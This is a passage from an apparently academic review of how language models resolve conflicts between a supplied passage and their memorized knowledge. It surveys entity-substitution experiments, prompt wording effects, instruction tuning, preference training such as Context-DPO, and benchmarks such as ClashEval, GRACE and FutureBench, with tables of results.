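A third part of the study shows that a name can influence an answer even when the model has no memory of the person. Mistral 7B was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. It replied that Li Wei did not, because the name was Chinese. Such associations between names and countries may also account for some of the resistance to altered passages that researchers attribute to memory.

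In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that better recall in a language did not always come with more resistance to the passage. They tested six models on PopQA questions translated into ten languages. Without a passage, all six answered most accurately in English. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, answered 52.7% correctly in English and 27.6% in Chinese. But when a passage contradicted a correct memorized answer, the models kept that answer most often in Chinese (16.4% of the time) and Japanese (15.3%), and least often in Afrikaans (10.7%).

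These rates cover only the questions a model could answer in each language. A model that can answer fewer questions in Chinese can probably answer mainly those about the most familiar facts, and it may be more likely to keep those answers when a passage contradicts them. This selection effect cannot explain the whole ranking, since five of the six models could answer the fewest questions in Bengali, which ranked below both Chinese and Japanese. The differences between languages are also small. On StrategyQA, where questions require several facts, models were more resistant in well-resourced languages such as English and German. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text in a language matters more for reasoning questions than for questions about single entities.

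Aggarwal and colleagues' finding may partly reflect how many facts models can recall in each language. Their test asked about every famous person in every language, while Zhao and colleagues left out the answers a model couldn't recall. Neither study shows that a model is more likely to keep a given memorized answer, despite an altered passage, in a language where it recalls more facts.

### Asking what Bob said

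Zhou and colleagues changed the question instead of the fact. They reasoned that people can answer a factual question from memory but have to listen to a speaker to know the speaker's opinion. So they turned the passage into a quotation that begins "Bob said" and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question. They also tried the plainer addition "based on the given text", and instructions written by a language model that said to read the passage.

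The researchers also tried putting worked examples before the question. Some prompts contained up to 16 ordinary examples, and others contained altered ones, in which the passage stated a false fact and the answer followed it. The researchers chose examples similar to the test question. The table shows results for entity substitutions on Natural Questions, using only questions that each model could answer without a passage. GPT-3.5 here is the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model from the section on size.

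| Wording of the prompt | Worked examples | GPT-3.5: substitute | GPT-3.5: original | GPT-3.5: ratio | Llama 2 7B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | None | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| "Based on the given text" | None | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Bob's opinion | None | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | None | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
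| Plain question | Ordinary | 43.3% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 41.1% |
| Plain question | Altered | 86.9% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | Altered | 90.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

When asked for Bob's opinion, GPT-3.5 gave the original answer 22 percentage points less often and the substitute 20 points more often, so the lower ratio does mean that it followed the passage more often. In one example, the passage replaces Lady Gaga with "Bosco" as the performer at a Super Bowl halftime show but still mentions her album *Joanne*. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain question but "Bosco" when asked for Bob's opinion, so it could still find the substitute in the passage despite the leftover clue.

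The change of wording also changes which answer is correct. A model can answer that Bob named Bosco without implying that Bosco performed. If the question is only who performed, it may reasonably be read as being about the real event. Some of the memorized answers in earlier experiments may therefore come from questions that left it unclear whether the model should report the passage or give the true answer.

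Altered examples had a larger effect than the change of wording, probably because they show the model that the passage takes priority. Ordinary examples made GPT-3.5 rely more on memory. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such examples, which contain true facts from Wikipedia, encourage the model to answer without the passage. But ordinary examples slightly lowered Llama 2 7B's ratio, so they don't harm every model.

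The gains were smaller or less consistent on a second task, identifying the relation between two entities in a text. The best prompt cut GPT-3.5's ratio from 22.5% to 11.6%. For Llama 2 7B, asking for Bob's opinion and adding an instruction cut the ratio only from 81.6% to 72.8%, while giving altered examples with the plain question cut it to 16.2%.

Zhou and colleagues found that their prompts barely changed accuracy on unaltered passages. GPT-3.5's reply contained the correct answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt and 92.7% with a prompt that asked for Bob's opinion and included an instruction and altered examples. But the model could already answer these questions from memory, so the comparison doesn't show how the prompts affect accuracy on passages about unfamiliar facts.

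### Five ways to ask for a capital

Zhou and colleagues changed the wording to make models follow the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues found that much smaller changes, unrelated to whether the text should be trusted, can have a larger effect. After the same false statement, they asked for the capital with either the question used by Yu and colleagues or one of four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Each of the 31 models received 2,000 prompts in each of the five wordings.

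Post-trained Qwen3 14B gave the memorized capital 0.0% of the time with the question, 71.0% with the plain unfinished sentence and 95.0% with "Of course". The rate for Qwen3 32B rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. The paper's abstract reports an effect of up to 80 percentage points, but its main text reports up to 95. The lower figure probably comes from a separate test on Pythia models, where the paper reports differences of at least 80 points.

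The next table shows the gap between the highest and lowest rates that each model reached across the five wordings.

| Family | Difference between wordings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6 to 16.4 |
| Pythia | 22.6 (160 million parameters) to 89.8 (12 billion) |
| Qwen3, base | 83.3 (1.7 billion), 91.5 (8 billion), 71.5 (14 billion) |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 92.7 (4 billion), 94.3 (8 billion), 95.0 (14 billion), 93.0 (32 billion) |
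| Ministral-3 | Up to 81.3 (base), 67.4 (instruction-tuned), 82.4 (reasoning) |

"Of course" may suggest that common knowledge follows, and the question format may resemble reading exercises in the models' training data, but these explanations don't cover all the results. In Pythia models, "Poland's capital is" strongly favoured the memorized answer when it came straight after the false statement, but had the opposite effect when a paragraph about plant cells separated them. Fouilhé and colleagues say it is unclear which features of the wording are responsible. They also tested the post-trained models without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, so the rates in ordinary use could differ.

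A memorization rate measured with a single wording therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. With the question format, post-trained Qwen3 14B seems to rely less on memory than the largest GPT-2, which gave the memorized capital 31% of the time in the main test. With "Of course", Qwen3 14B reaches 95%, while the wording changed no GPT-2 model's rate by more than 16.4 points, so the order of the two almost certainly reverses. Fouilhé and colleagues also tested frequency only with the question format, so Qwen3 14B might show an effect of frequency with a wording that produces memorized answers more often.

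Comparisons within one wording, such as those between frequent and rare countries in the same model, are still informative, but they may not hold for other wordings. Comparisons between models need several wordings and should report the range, because an average depends on which wordings the experimenters chose. Adding more questions doesn't remove this dependence on wording. The main test used 47,299 prompts for capitals, which makes the random error very small, but every prompt asked for the capital in the same words.

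## What do post-training and training on altered passages change?

Companies turn a base model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with suitable replies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models follow supplied text more closely at first, but the effect did not last. The initial increase is to be expected, since many of the instructions include a text to summarize or answer from.

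### Reliance on the text rises, then falls

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B for up to two passes through one of three instruction datasets, and tested each model repeatedly along the way. Ordinary entity substitution often misses some mentions of the answer, so they built two tests of their own and took a third from an existing benchmark. The first uses biographies of 500 real people, written to a fixed pattern so that a program can reliably replace names and achievements. The second has 400 questions about invented world events, with the answers at varying positions in the text. The third asks for an unexpected ending to a famous quotation, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

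As Llama 2 7B trained on the TULU dataset, the share of replies that followed the text rose from about 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. On the invented events alone, the share rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on standard tests of maths, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising long after the peak, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the decline. Telling the model to give priority to the text did not prevent the decline.

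Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the decline. It remained when they removed all overlap between the fine-tuning data and the facts in the test passages, which ruled out the possibility that the model had learned contradictory facts during fine-tuning. It also appeared when they trained only on the roughly 30% of the Alpaca dataset that includes a text, which ruled out a shortage of such examples as the cause.

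Their own explanation starts with whether the model needs the text to answer. Suppose a training example states that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument Emmy played. The model can learn the answer only from the text, so they call the example *context-critical*. If the example is about Einstein instead, the model may already know the answer, in which case the text is redundant.

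Training changes the weights most in response to examples the model still gets wrong. With the usual loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct answer, the pressure to raise that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. The pressures are then 0.9 and 0.4, and training mainly improves the model's use of the text. Once *p* reaches 0.95 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein, the pressures are 0.05 and 0.2, so the pressure is now four times as large for Einstein, the answer the model has also memorized. The model can improve on that example by drawing more on memory, which weakens its reliance on the text in general.

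These probabilities are only an illustration. Goyal and colleagues derived the same rise and fall mathematically for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They also found that a Llama 7B model's attention to the text rose and then fell during training, though they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers. In redundant examples like the Einstein one, the text also contains the answer, so the argument holds only if the model can improve on them more easily by using memory than by using the text.

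This may also explain why correct training passages nearly eliminated memorized answers in the T5 readers of 2021. Those readers probably knew few of the answers beforehand. In *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022), a T5 model with 11 billion parameters got only 27.7% of a set of Natural Questions right, even after training to answer without a passage. Most of the training questions were therefore context-critical for T5. A newer model knows many more of the answers, so the same passages would more often be redundant and could teach it to rely on memory.

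Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied a related loss in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They found that instruction-tuned models became worse at extracting information from the user's text when the prompt used the chat template, the format that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Instructions that depend on a supplied text were rare in all three tuning datasets examined in the paper's 2024 version, which may teach a model to give the user's words less weight. Marking such instructions with an indicator during fine-tuning improved results on tasks that need the text. Rarity can't fully explain the decline that Goyal and colleagues observed, because that decline also occurred when every training example had a text. But the two studies measured different things, since a model can lose some ability to find information in a text even when the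 text doesn't conflict with its memory.

The share of training examples that include a passage affects how much a model relies on passages it is given. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned with passages paid more attention to them, stored less knowledge, and relied less on the knowledge they had stored. Uzunoglu and colleagues found similar results when they varied the relevance of the training documents.

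### Base models and their post-trained versions

Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with the post-trained versions that their developers released. Post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. So post-training has no consistent effect on reliance on memory, even for two versions of the same base model.

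The Qwen3 average also combines very different results from different model sizes. On world capitals, memorized answers almost disappeared after post-training in the 14-billion-parameter model but became somewhat more common in the 8-billion-parameter model. A drop in memorized answers also did not always come with much more use of the text. Across all six kinds of fact, the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model adopted the false statement only 9 percentage points more often than its base version (49% against 40%). Many of its remaining replies must have matched neither answer.

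These results are difficult to compare with those of Goyal and colleagues. Comparing a base model with a finished model can't show whether reliance on the text peaked partway through training. Companies also combine instruction tuning with other kinds of training. And because changing only the wording of the prompt moved post-trained Qwen3 14B from 0% to 95% memorized answers, another prompt might reverse the effect in some models.

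### Adding altered passages to the training data

Longpre and colleagues proposed training readers on knowledge conflicts. They started with the Natural Questions training set and its retrieved passages. Wherever a passage contained an answer they could replace, they added a copy with a corpus substitution and used the substitute as the correct output. The copies made the training set 25% larger. The table shows the T5 reader's results before and after this change.

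| Test questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| Development set, answer overlap | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| Development set, no answer overlap | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The ratio dropped to almost zero on all four sets. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points on the training questions (printed as 5.0 in the paper) and rose on every other set. The original reader could probably answer some training questions from memory even when it failed to find the answer in the passage, and the new training removed part of that advantage. A retrieval system mostly receives new questions, so this loss matters less than the 7.1-point gain on questions without answer overlap.

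It is less certain that the conflicts themselves caused that gain. Every altered copy contains its answer, but many of the retrieved passages do not. If about half of the original training passages contained the answer, as in the data of Chen and colleagues, adding the altered copies raised the share to nearly 60%. Better training passages reduce reliance on memory even without conflicts. Adding the same number of correct, unaltered passages would have separated the two effects, but Longpre and colleagues report no such test.

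Aharoni and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reported the share of substitute answers, which the ratio doesn't show. T5 with 11 billion parameters gave the substitute 79.6% of the time after training on both original and altered Natural Questions passages, compared with 66.8% after training on originals alone.

### Teaching a model when to ignore the passage

A reader that learns to trust every passage will also trust irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues therefore developed *knowledge-aware fine-tuning*, which trains a model to put a relevant passage before its memory and its memory before an irrelevant passage. If *M* is the model before fine-tuning and *M′* the model afterwards, the goal for a question *q* with passage *c* is

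*M′*(*c* + *q*) = *a* if *c* supports the answer *a*, and *M′*(*c* + *q*) = *M*(*q*) if *c* is irrelevant.

The model has to infer from the passage which case applies. Each training example also requires it to identify the source of its answer.

| Passage in training | Answer the model learns to give | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct answer | The correct answer | From context |
| Altered to support a substitute | The substitute | From context |
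| Irrelevant | The model's own closed-book answer | Irrelevant context |
| None | The model's own closed-book answer | Empty context |

In the last two cases, the target is the model's own answer even when it is wrong, so the model is never trained to produce a fact found in neither the passage nor its memory. But each model then needs its own training set, built from its closed-book answers.

Li and colleagues built the data from four public datasets. Going by their sampling weights, altered passages made up only about 5% of the training examples. The irrelevant passages included some on the same topic as the question, which are harder to reject than random text. One question, about how British art survived in Normandy, was paired with a passage about Norman art in Britain. A T5 model with ordinary fine-tuning copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage, while the model with knowledge-aware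 fine-tuning answered "In museums" and labelled the passage irrelevant.

The largest model, PaLM with 540 billion parameters, followed altered passages 24 times as often after knowledge-aware fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning, which trained it to give the correct answer whatever the passage said. The multiple is so large partly because the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was at most about 4%, since 24 times a higher rate would exceed 100%. Accuracy on unaltered passages stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from training on altered passages, and knowledge-aware fine-tuning was the only kind that made every model more controllable than before.

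When trained on altered passages, PaLM 540B also scored six times as high as the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and 1.6 times as high as the model before fine-tuning, on avoiding answers taken from an irrelevant passage. Li and colleagues call this measure robustness. It counts a reply as a success if fewer than half of its words, excluding common ones, appear in the passage. An invented answer can therefore count as a success, so the score doesn't show that the model used something it knew.

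The two kinds of training example had largely separate effects. T5 became much less controllable when Li and colleagues reduced or removed the altered passages, and much less robust when they reduced or removed the irrelevant ones. Including altered passages reduced robustness only slightly.

Training on false answers could teach a model falsehoods that it later repeats when there is no passage. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated their closed-book count of replies that matched the false answers after fine-tuning. The rate rose only from 6.6% to 6.8% for T5 XXL and from 0.6% to 0.7% for PaLM 540B. The largest increase was from 6.1% to 7.2%, in the smaller T5. The models had evidently learned to give these answers only when the passage supported them. The training examples without a passage probably helped, because they taught the models to keep their original answers. A method that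 used only altered passages might do worse on this check.

The controllability test favours the method because the test passages came from the same procedure as the altered training passages. Large gains on them don't guarantee similar gains on documents that contradict the model in some other way.

### One answer from the passage and one from memory

*DisentQA* trains T5 to give two answers to each question, a contextual answer based on the passage followed by a parametric answer from memory, so that a user can see when they disagree. The training data includes original passages, altered passages, empty passages and random passages from other questions. The target for the parametric answer is always the original answer in the dataset. The target for the contextual answer is whatever the passage supports, or "unanswerable" if the passage is empty or random.

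The table compares three versions of the 11-billion-parameter model, all of which also trained on the original passages.

| Additional training passages | Contextual answer matched the substitute | Two answers identical, altered passage | "Unanswerable" for a random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 76.9% | 92.5% | – |
| Empty and random | 64.6% | 99.7% | 35.6% |
| Altered, empty and random | 84.9% | 18.5% | 99.5% |

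Only the version trained with all the additional passages learned to separate the two answers, probably because the others could do well in training without learning to. With only altered passages added, the two target answers were the same in about 74% of the training examples, so a model that wrote one answer twice would usually be right. With only empty and random passages added, the targets differed only when the first was "unanswerable", so the model never practised giving two different names.

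A model trained on the same passages to give only a contextual answer matched the substitute 85.0% of the time, so the gain in following the passage didn't depend on giving two answers. On unaltered passages, the two-answer model was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a model with ordinary training. Aharoni and colleagues read the 73 cases where the two-answer model failed and the ordinary model succeeded. They judged 14 of the two-answer model's answers to be correct, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". In 8 other cases, it had wrongly declined to answer.

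Even when the model's answers from the passage and from memory differ, the answer from memory (the parametric answer) may not be useful. With an altered passage, the parametric answer matched the original only 44.7% of the time, so in at least 37% of cases the two answers differed but the parametric answer was not the expected one. Some of these answers were still reasonable. Asked for "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave the substitute, Jason Momoa, from the passage and Kanye West from memory. West did appear on the show, but the recorded answer was Jonathan Cheban.

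The parametric answers don't come from memory alone either. Only 31.1% matched the original answer when there was no passage, and the altered passages apparently help the model recall the original through the details that still point to it. The substitute sometimes affects the parametric answer as well. When "Robert Remak" replaced Sigmund Freud in a passage about the founding of psychoanalysis, the model named Remak in both answers.

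Much of this memory also comes from the fine-tuning. On questions whose answers did not appear in the training data, the parametric answer was right 12.7% of the time with an altered passage and 7.4% with none. Because the training target is the dataset's answer, rather than the model's own answer as in knowledge-aware fine-tuning, the model learns new answers while it learns to separate memorized answers from those in the passage. Its parametric answers are therefore a less reliable guide to what it knew before fine-tuning.

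Oddly, the two-answer model did better on altered passages (84.9%) than on unaltered ones (78.1%). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may detect that the altered text is slightly unnatural. A real document that was newer than the model would not contain this clue.

### Rewarding the faithful answer over the stubborn one

*Context-DPO* applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training technique, to the problem. DPO trains a model on a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, rather than on one correct reply. The examples come from ConFiQA, the benchmark that replaces facts along a chain. One question asks for the head of state of the country of which the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen. In the altered text, Moore is American and the American president is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The better reply follows the altered facts to Komšić, and the worse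 one follows the true facts to Charles III.

For a prompt *x* with the better reply *y*⁺ and the worse reply *y*⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β · log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the faithful reply gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

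Without this training, even strong models of the time did badly on ConFiQA. On questions that needed a single fact, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 12.1% of the time and the original answer 56.7% of the time. The scoring was strict, since a reply that mentioned the original answer or denied the new one didn't count as faithful. The benchmark also uses popular entities, whose facts models have probably memorized well.

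The next table shows how the training affected four open models. The percentages in the middle and last columns are the shares of replies that gave the text's answer.

| Model | Memorization ratio, one fact | Faithful, one fact | Faithful, chain with every fact altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.4% → 3.5% | 61.5% → 92.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% → 15.4% | 35.8% → 69.7% | 21.7% → 48.9% |
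| Mistral 7B | 50.8% → 12.3% | 39.3% → 78.6% | 14.1% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.4% → 13.5% | 24.0% → 74.3% | 10.0% → 54.9% |

*Context-DPO* reports average improvements of 35% to 280%, but these are relative to very different starting points. It gives 78% for Llama 3 8B, although the figure calculated from its own results is about 99%. After training, all four models still failed on roughly half of the questions that required a whole chain of altered facts. Some of those failures may be reasoning mistakes, since these questions require combining up to four steps.

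The gains carried over to altered Natural Questions passages, where the share of replies containing the substitute rose from 51–61% before training to 89–98% afterwards, depending on the model. The scoring there was looser, because a reply that contained the substitute counted even if it also contained the original answer. Before training, 60.7% of Llama 3's replies contained the substitute and 69.5% contained the original answer, so at least 30% contained both.

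In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful replies had almost no effect. It raised Llama 2's share of faithful replies to single-fact questions from 61.5% to 63.2%, and Qwen2's from 24.0% to 24.8%. *Context-DPO* concludes that a model needs to see the stubborn reply as well, but Longpre, Li, Aharoni and their colleagues all obtained large effects without stubborn replies. Fine-tuning may have had less effect here because the ConFiQA replies spell out a chain of reasoning, so the altered names are only a small part of what the model learns to write. The comparison may also have used too little ordinary fine-tuning for it to work.

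*Context-DPO* checked for side effects by testing the models, without any supplied text, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No score fell by more than about two points and some rose slightly, which suggests that the training left the models' stored knowledge mostly intact. The test didn't cover irrelevant retrieved text, and the training pairs gave the models no practice at rejecting it. *Context-DPO* acknowledges that the method had not been tested extensively in ordinary retrieval systems.

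### How far the training carries

Training on altered passages teaches a model to follow them, but not necessarily to follow other text that contradicts its memory. When Goyal and colleagues added entity substitutions to instruction tuning, models followed the supplied text more often in question answering but did no better on other kinds of conflict, such as having to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. They also tried updating only the parts of the network that determine where attention goes, and not those that can more easily store facts. The models then relied more on the text in some tasks, but could do worse on standard benchmarks.

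*Context-DPO* found somewhat wider transfer. Its models became better at answering questions when instructed to treat certain facts as changed. With five worked examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.3%, and Llama 2 7B's from 74.5% to 80.2%. This task is still question answering about replaced facts, so these gains don't contradict the narrower result.

More recent work also builds on this kind of data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds ConFiQA to a retrieval system's training data, citing Goyal and colleagues' finding on redundant examples as the reason. Ju and colleagues designed Faithfulness-QA mainly for training and set aside 79,275 of its 99,094 examples for it. Each record contains both the original and altered passages, so a developer could also build preference pairs from it.

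Ju and colleagues tested no models on the dataset, but the earlier experiments suggest two problems with training on it. First, all its passages are supposed to contain an answer, and in Li and colleagues' tests, models trained only on relevant passages became the worst at rejecting irrelevant ones. A developer would need to add irrelevant passages from elsewhere. Second, some of the altered passages may not support their recorded answer, as in the Maldives example. Training on these would teach a model to give answers that the passage doesn't contain, which is the behavior the dataset is meant to correct.

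Training for faithfulness can also damage other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter replies do not fully explain the drop, because scores also fell clearly where replies before and after training were similar in length. Yamin and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to reason from false premises often degraded their stored knowledge. A check on misconceptions alone, like the one in *Context-DPO*, could miss either kind of loss.

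## When is the memorized answer the better one to give?

Entity-substitution experiments score the substitute answer as correct, although it is usually false. In the altered passage about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" is *faithful*, because it agrees with the supplied text, but it misinforms a user who wants to know whom the country fought. Answering "Germany" would be truthful but not faithful. A longer reply, such as "The passage names Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany", would report the text accurately and give the true answer, but strict scoring would count it as "other".

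A model that remembered every original answer and ignored every altered passage would have a memorization ratio of 100%, and all its answers would be true. Conversely, a system can give false answers by following the text it retrieves. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that the search engine had repeated its sources accurately. The advice about glue came from a forum user's joke, and the advice about rocks came from a piece of satire.

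### Reasons to follow the passage

Longpre and colleagues want models to follow the passage over their memorized answer because facts change after training and users need answers they can trace to a document. A correct document can greatly improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 8.8% of questions about news articles from March 2024 without the article and 97.1% with it.

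Li and colleagues add a practical argument for ranking a relevant passage above the model's memory. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive, and developers cannot easily ensure that it leaves the model's other knowledge unchanged. The corrected training text is also hard to prepare, because a fact may appear in many wordings or follow from several sentences together. Keeping a list of corrections in plain language and putting the appropriate one in the prompt would be much cheaper, but it works only if the model follows the correction over its memory. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to rank a relevant passage first, its memory second, and an irrelevant passage last. A false passage counts as relevant if it implies an answer, so it ranks above a correct memory. For future work, they suggest a longer order in which the model's memory ranks below some named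 sources and above others.

The argument from changing facts also applies only to some questions. A new document could correctly name a new chief executive of Amazon, but the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 can't change, so the only argument for answering "Taiwan" is the one about traceable answers.

### Reasons to keep the memorized answer

Longpre and colleagues concede that a model may have good reason to doubt a passage that puts an organization where a date belongs. They suggest that models that keep the original answer in such cases may be partly protected against attackers who plant false documents in a search index. That protection would be narrow, since an attacker can choose a plausible false answer.

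Xie and colleagues found models very receptive to coherent false text. They warn that many systems now get information from tools run by other companies, and that a dishonest developer or an attacker who has taken over a tool could make it return disinformation. Such text is also easy to produce, since ChatGPT wrote the passages that misled it.

A correction and a lie can have the same wording. A model that accepts any well-written passage naming a new chief executive will therefore accept both, while a model that rejects such passages will keep its outdated answers. An experiment needs both true and false passages to measure both kinds of error.

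### Measuring both errors

Wu and colleagues built ClashEval to measure both. They use *context bias* for cases where a model that was right unaided follows a false document, and *prior bias* for cases where a model keeps its own wrong answer even though the document is right. The table covers both kinds of case. The remaining replies matched neither the model's unaided answer nor the document.

| Model | False document: kept its correct answer | False document: adopted the false answer | True document: adopted the correct answer | True document: kept its wrong answer |
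|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

All six models adopted false answers far more often than they rejected true ones. Keeping a memorized answer against the document, the behaviour that worried researchers in 2021, was the rarer error here. (The paper also prints a context bias of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the figures above, apparently because the calculation divides by both groups of questions together.)

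Wu and colleagues also found that the more confident a model was in its unaided answer, the less likely it was to adopt the document's answer. Each rise of ten percentage points in the probability of the unaided answer reduced the chance of adoption by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. They used this to correct the models' choices by comparing a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and keeping the answer with the higher confidence. Models tend to give very high probabilities to answers they take from a document, so the better version of the method compared percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities.

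With this correction, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Choosing randomly between the two answers, while keeping wrong memorized answers equally often, gave only 57.5% accuracy, so the confidence scores contain information about which answer is correct. Measured on the table's scale, GPT-4o's rate of adopting false answers fell from 60.8% to 21.4%, but its rate of keeping its own wrong answers rose from 4% to 17%.

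The value of that trade depends on how often the documents are right. The correction prevents about 39 errors in every 100 conflicts with a false document and adds about 13 in every 100 conflicts with a true one. If the document is right in more than roughly three-quarters of conflicts, the correction causes more of these errors than it prevents. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this because it gives both kinds of conflict equal weight. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that ClashEval contains more false documents than a real collection would.

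### Why no fixed rule suits every collection

Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this point. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of passages that are right, among those that give an answer. If the system follows a fixed rule *φ*, its expected score is

*S*(π) = π · *S*(1) + (1 − π) · *S*(0),

where *S*(1) is its score when every passage is right and *S*(0) its score when every passage is wrong. This is a straight line. For example, a system that always repeats the passage scores 2π − 1, which is 0.8 if 90% of the passages are right and −0.4 if 30% are. Someone who knows π can pick the best rule for each collection, and so always does at least as well as any single rule.

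When the passage and the model's memory disagree, a system also needs evidence about which one to believe. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(passage right | *E*) / *P*(memory right | *E*) = (*ρ*ₚ / *ρ*ₘ) × *P*(*E* | passage right) / *P*(*E* | memory right),

where *E* is the evidence, and *ρ*ₚ and *ρ*ₘ are the shares of conflicts in which the passage and the memory are right. Suppose the passage is right six times as often as memory in one collection. The model recalls its answer very consistently, which is three times as likely when memory is right as when the passage is. The odds still favour the passage by two to one. In a collection where the two are right equally often, the same consistent recall would favour memory by three to one.

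Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, which pairs each question with different sets of facts from Wikidata. The facts may include the right answer, omit it, replace it with a wrong one, or include both. Each method's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that follow the supplied facts, or leave the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 on right facts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that start from the model's memory scored −8 and −2 on wrong facts, but only 40 and 1 on right ones.

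The size of the disagreement between the context and the model's memory does not help to choose between them. The AdaCAD method pushes a model further towards the context the more the context changes its predictions. When the context contained wrong facts, AdaCAD pushed about equally hard whether Llama 3.1 8B had the right answer in memory or not (0.375 against 0.367). Given wrong facts about questions it could answer unaided, Llama answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

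Pham Van and Tran's system has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each note is, and lets the user set π. It scored 45.3 overall with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. In a preregistered test on ClashEval, it beat two other methods by 12 and 26 points. For the GRACE comparison across different mixtures of right and wrong facts, they gave the system the true value of π, which the owner of a real document collection would have to estimate.

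There are few estimates of the share of conflicts in which the passage is right. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* describes knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved data, while Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. Both claims can be true, because paragraphs can disagree without most of them contradicting the model, but neither source gives the share of conflicts in which the passage is right.

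### Asking the model to check the passage

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to check the passage before using it. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested this with 3,629 questions about dated news events. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer for each question. (Lai and Huang also describe an earlier successor to ClashEval, *To Trust or Not to Trust?* from 2025, which used true and false contexts to develop ways of resolving conflicts by confidence.)

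Under the baseline prompt, models could use both the passage and their memory, and had to give the answer they believed correct when the two conflicted. Under a second prompt, "Verify", they had to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. The table shows the results for events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline → Verify | Correct with a true passage, baseline → Verify |
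|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
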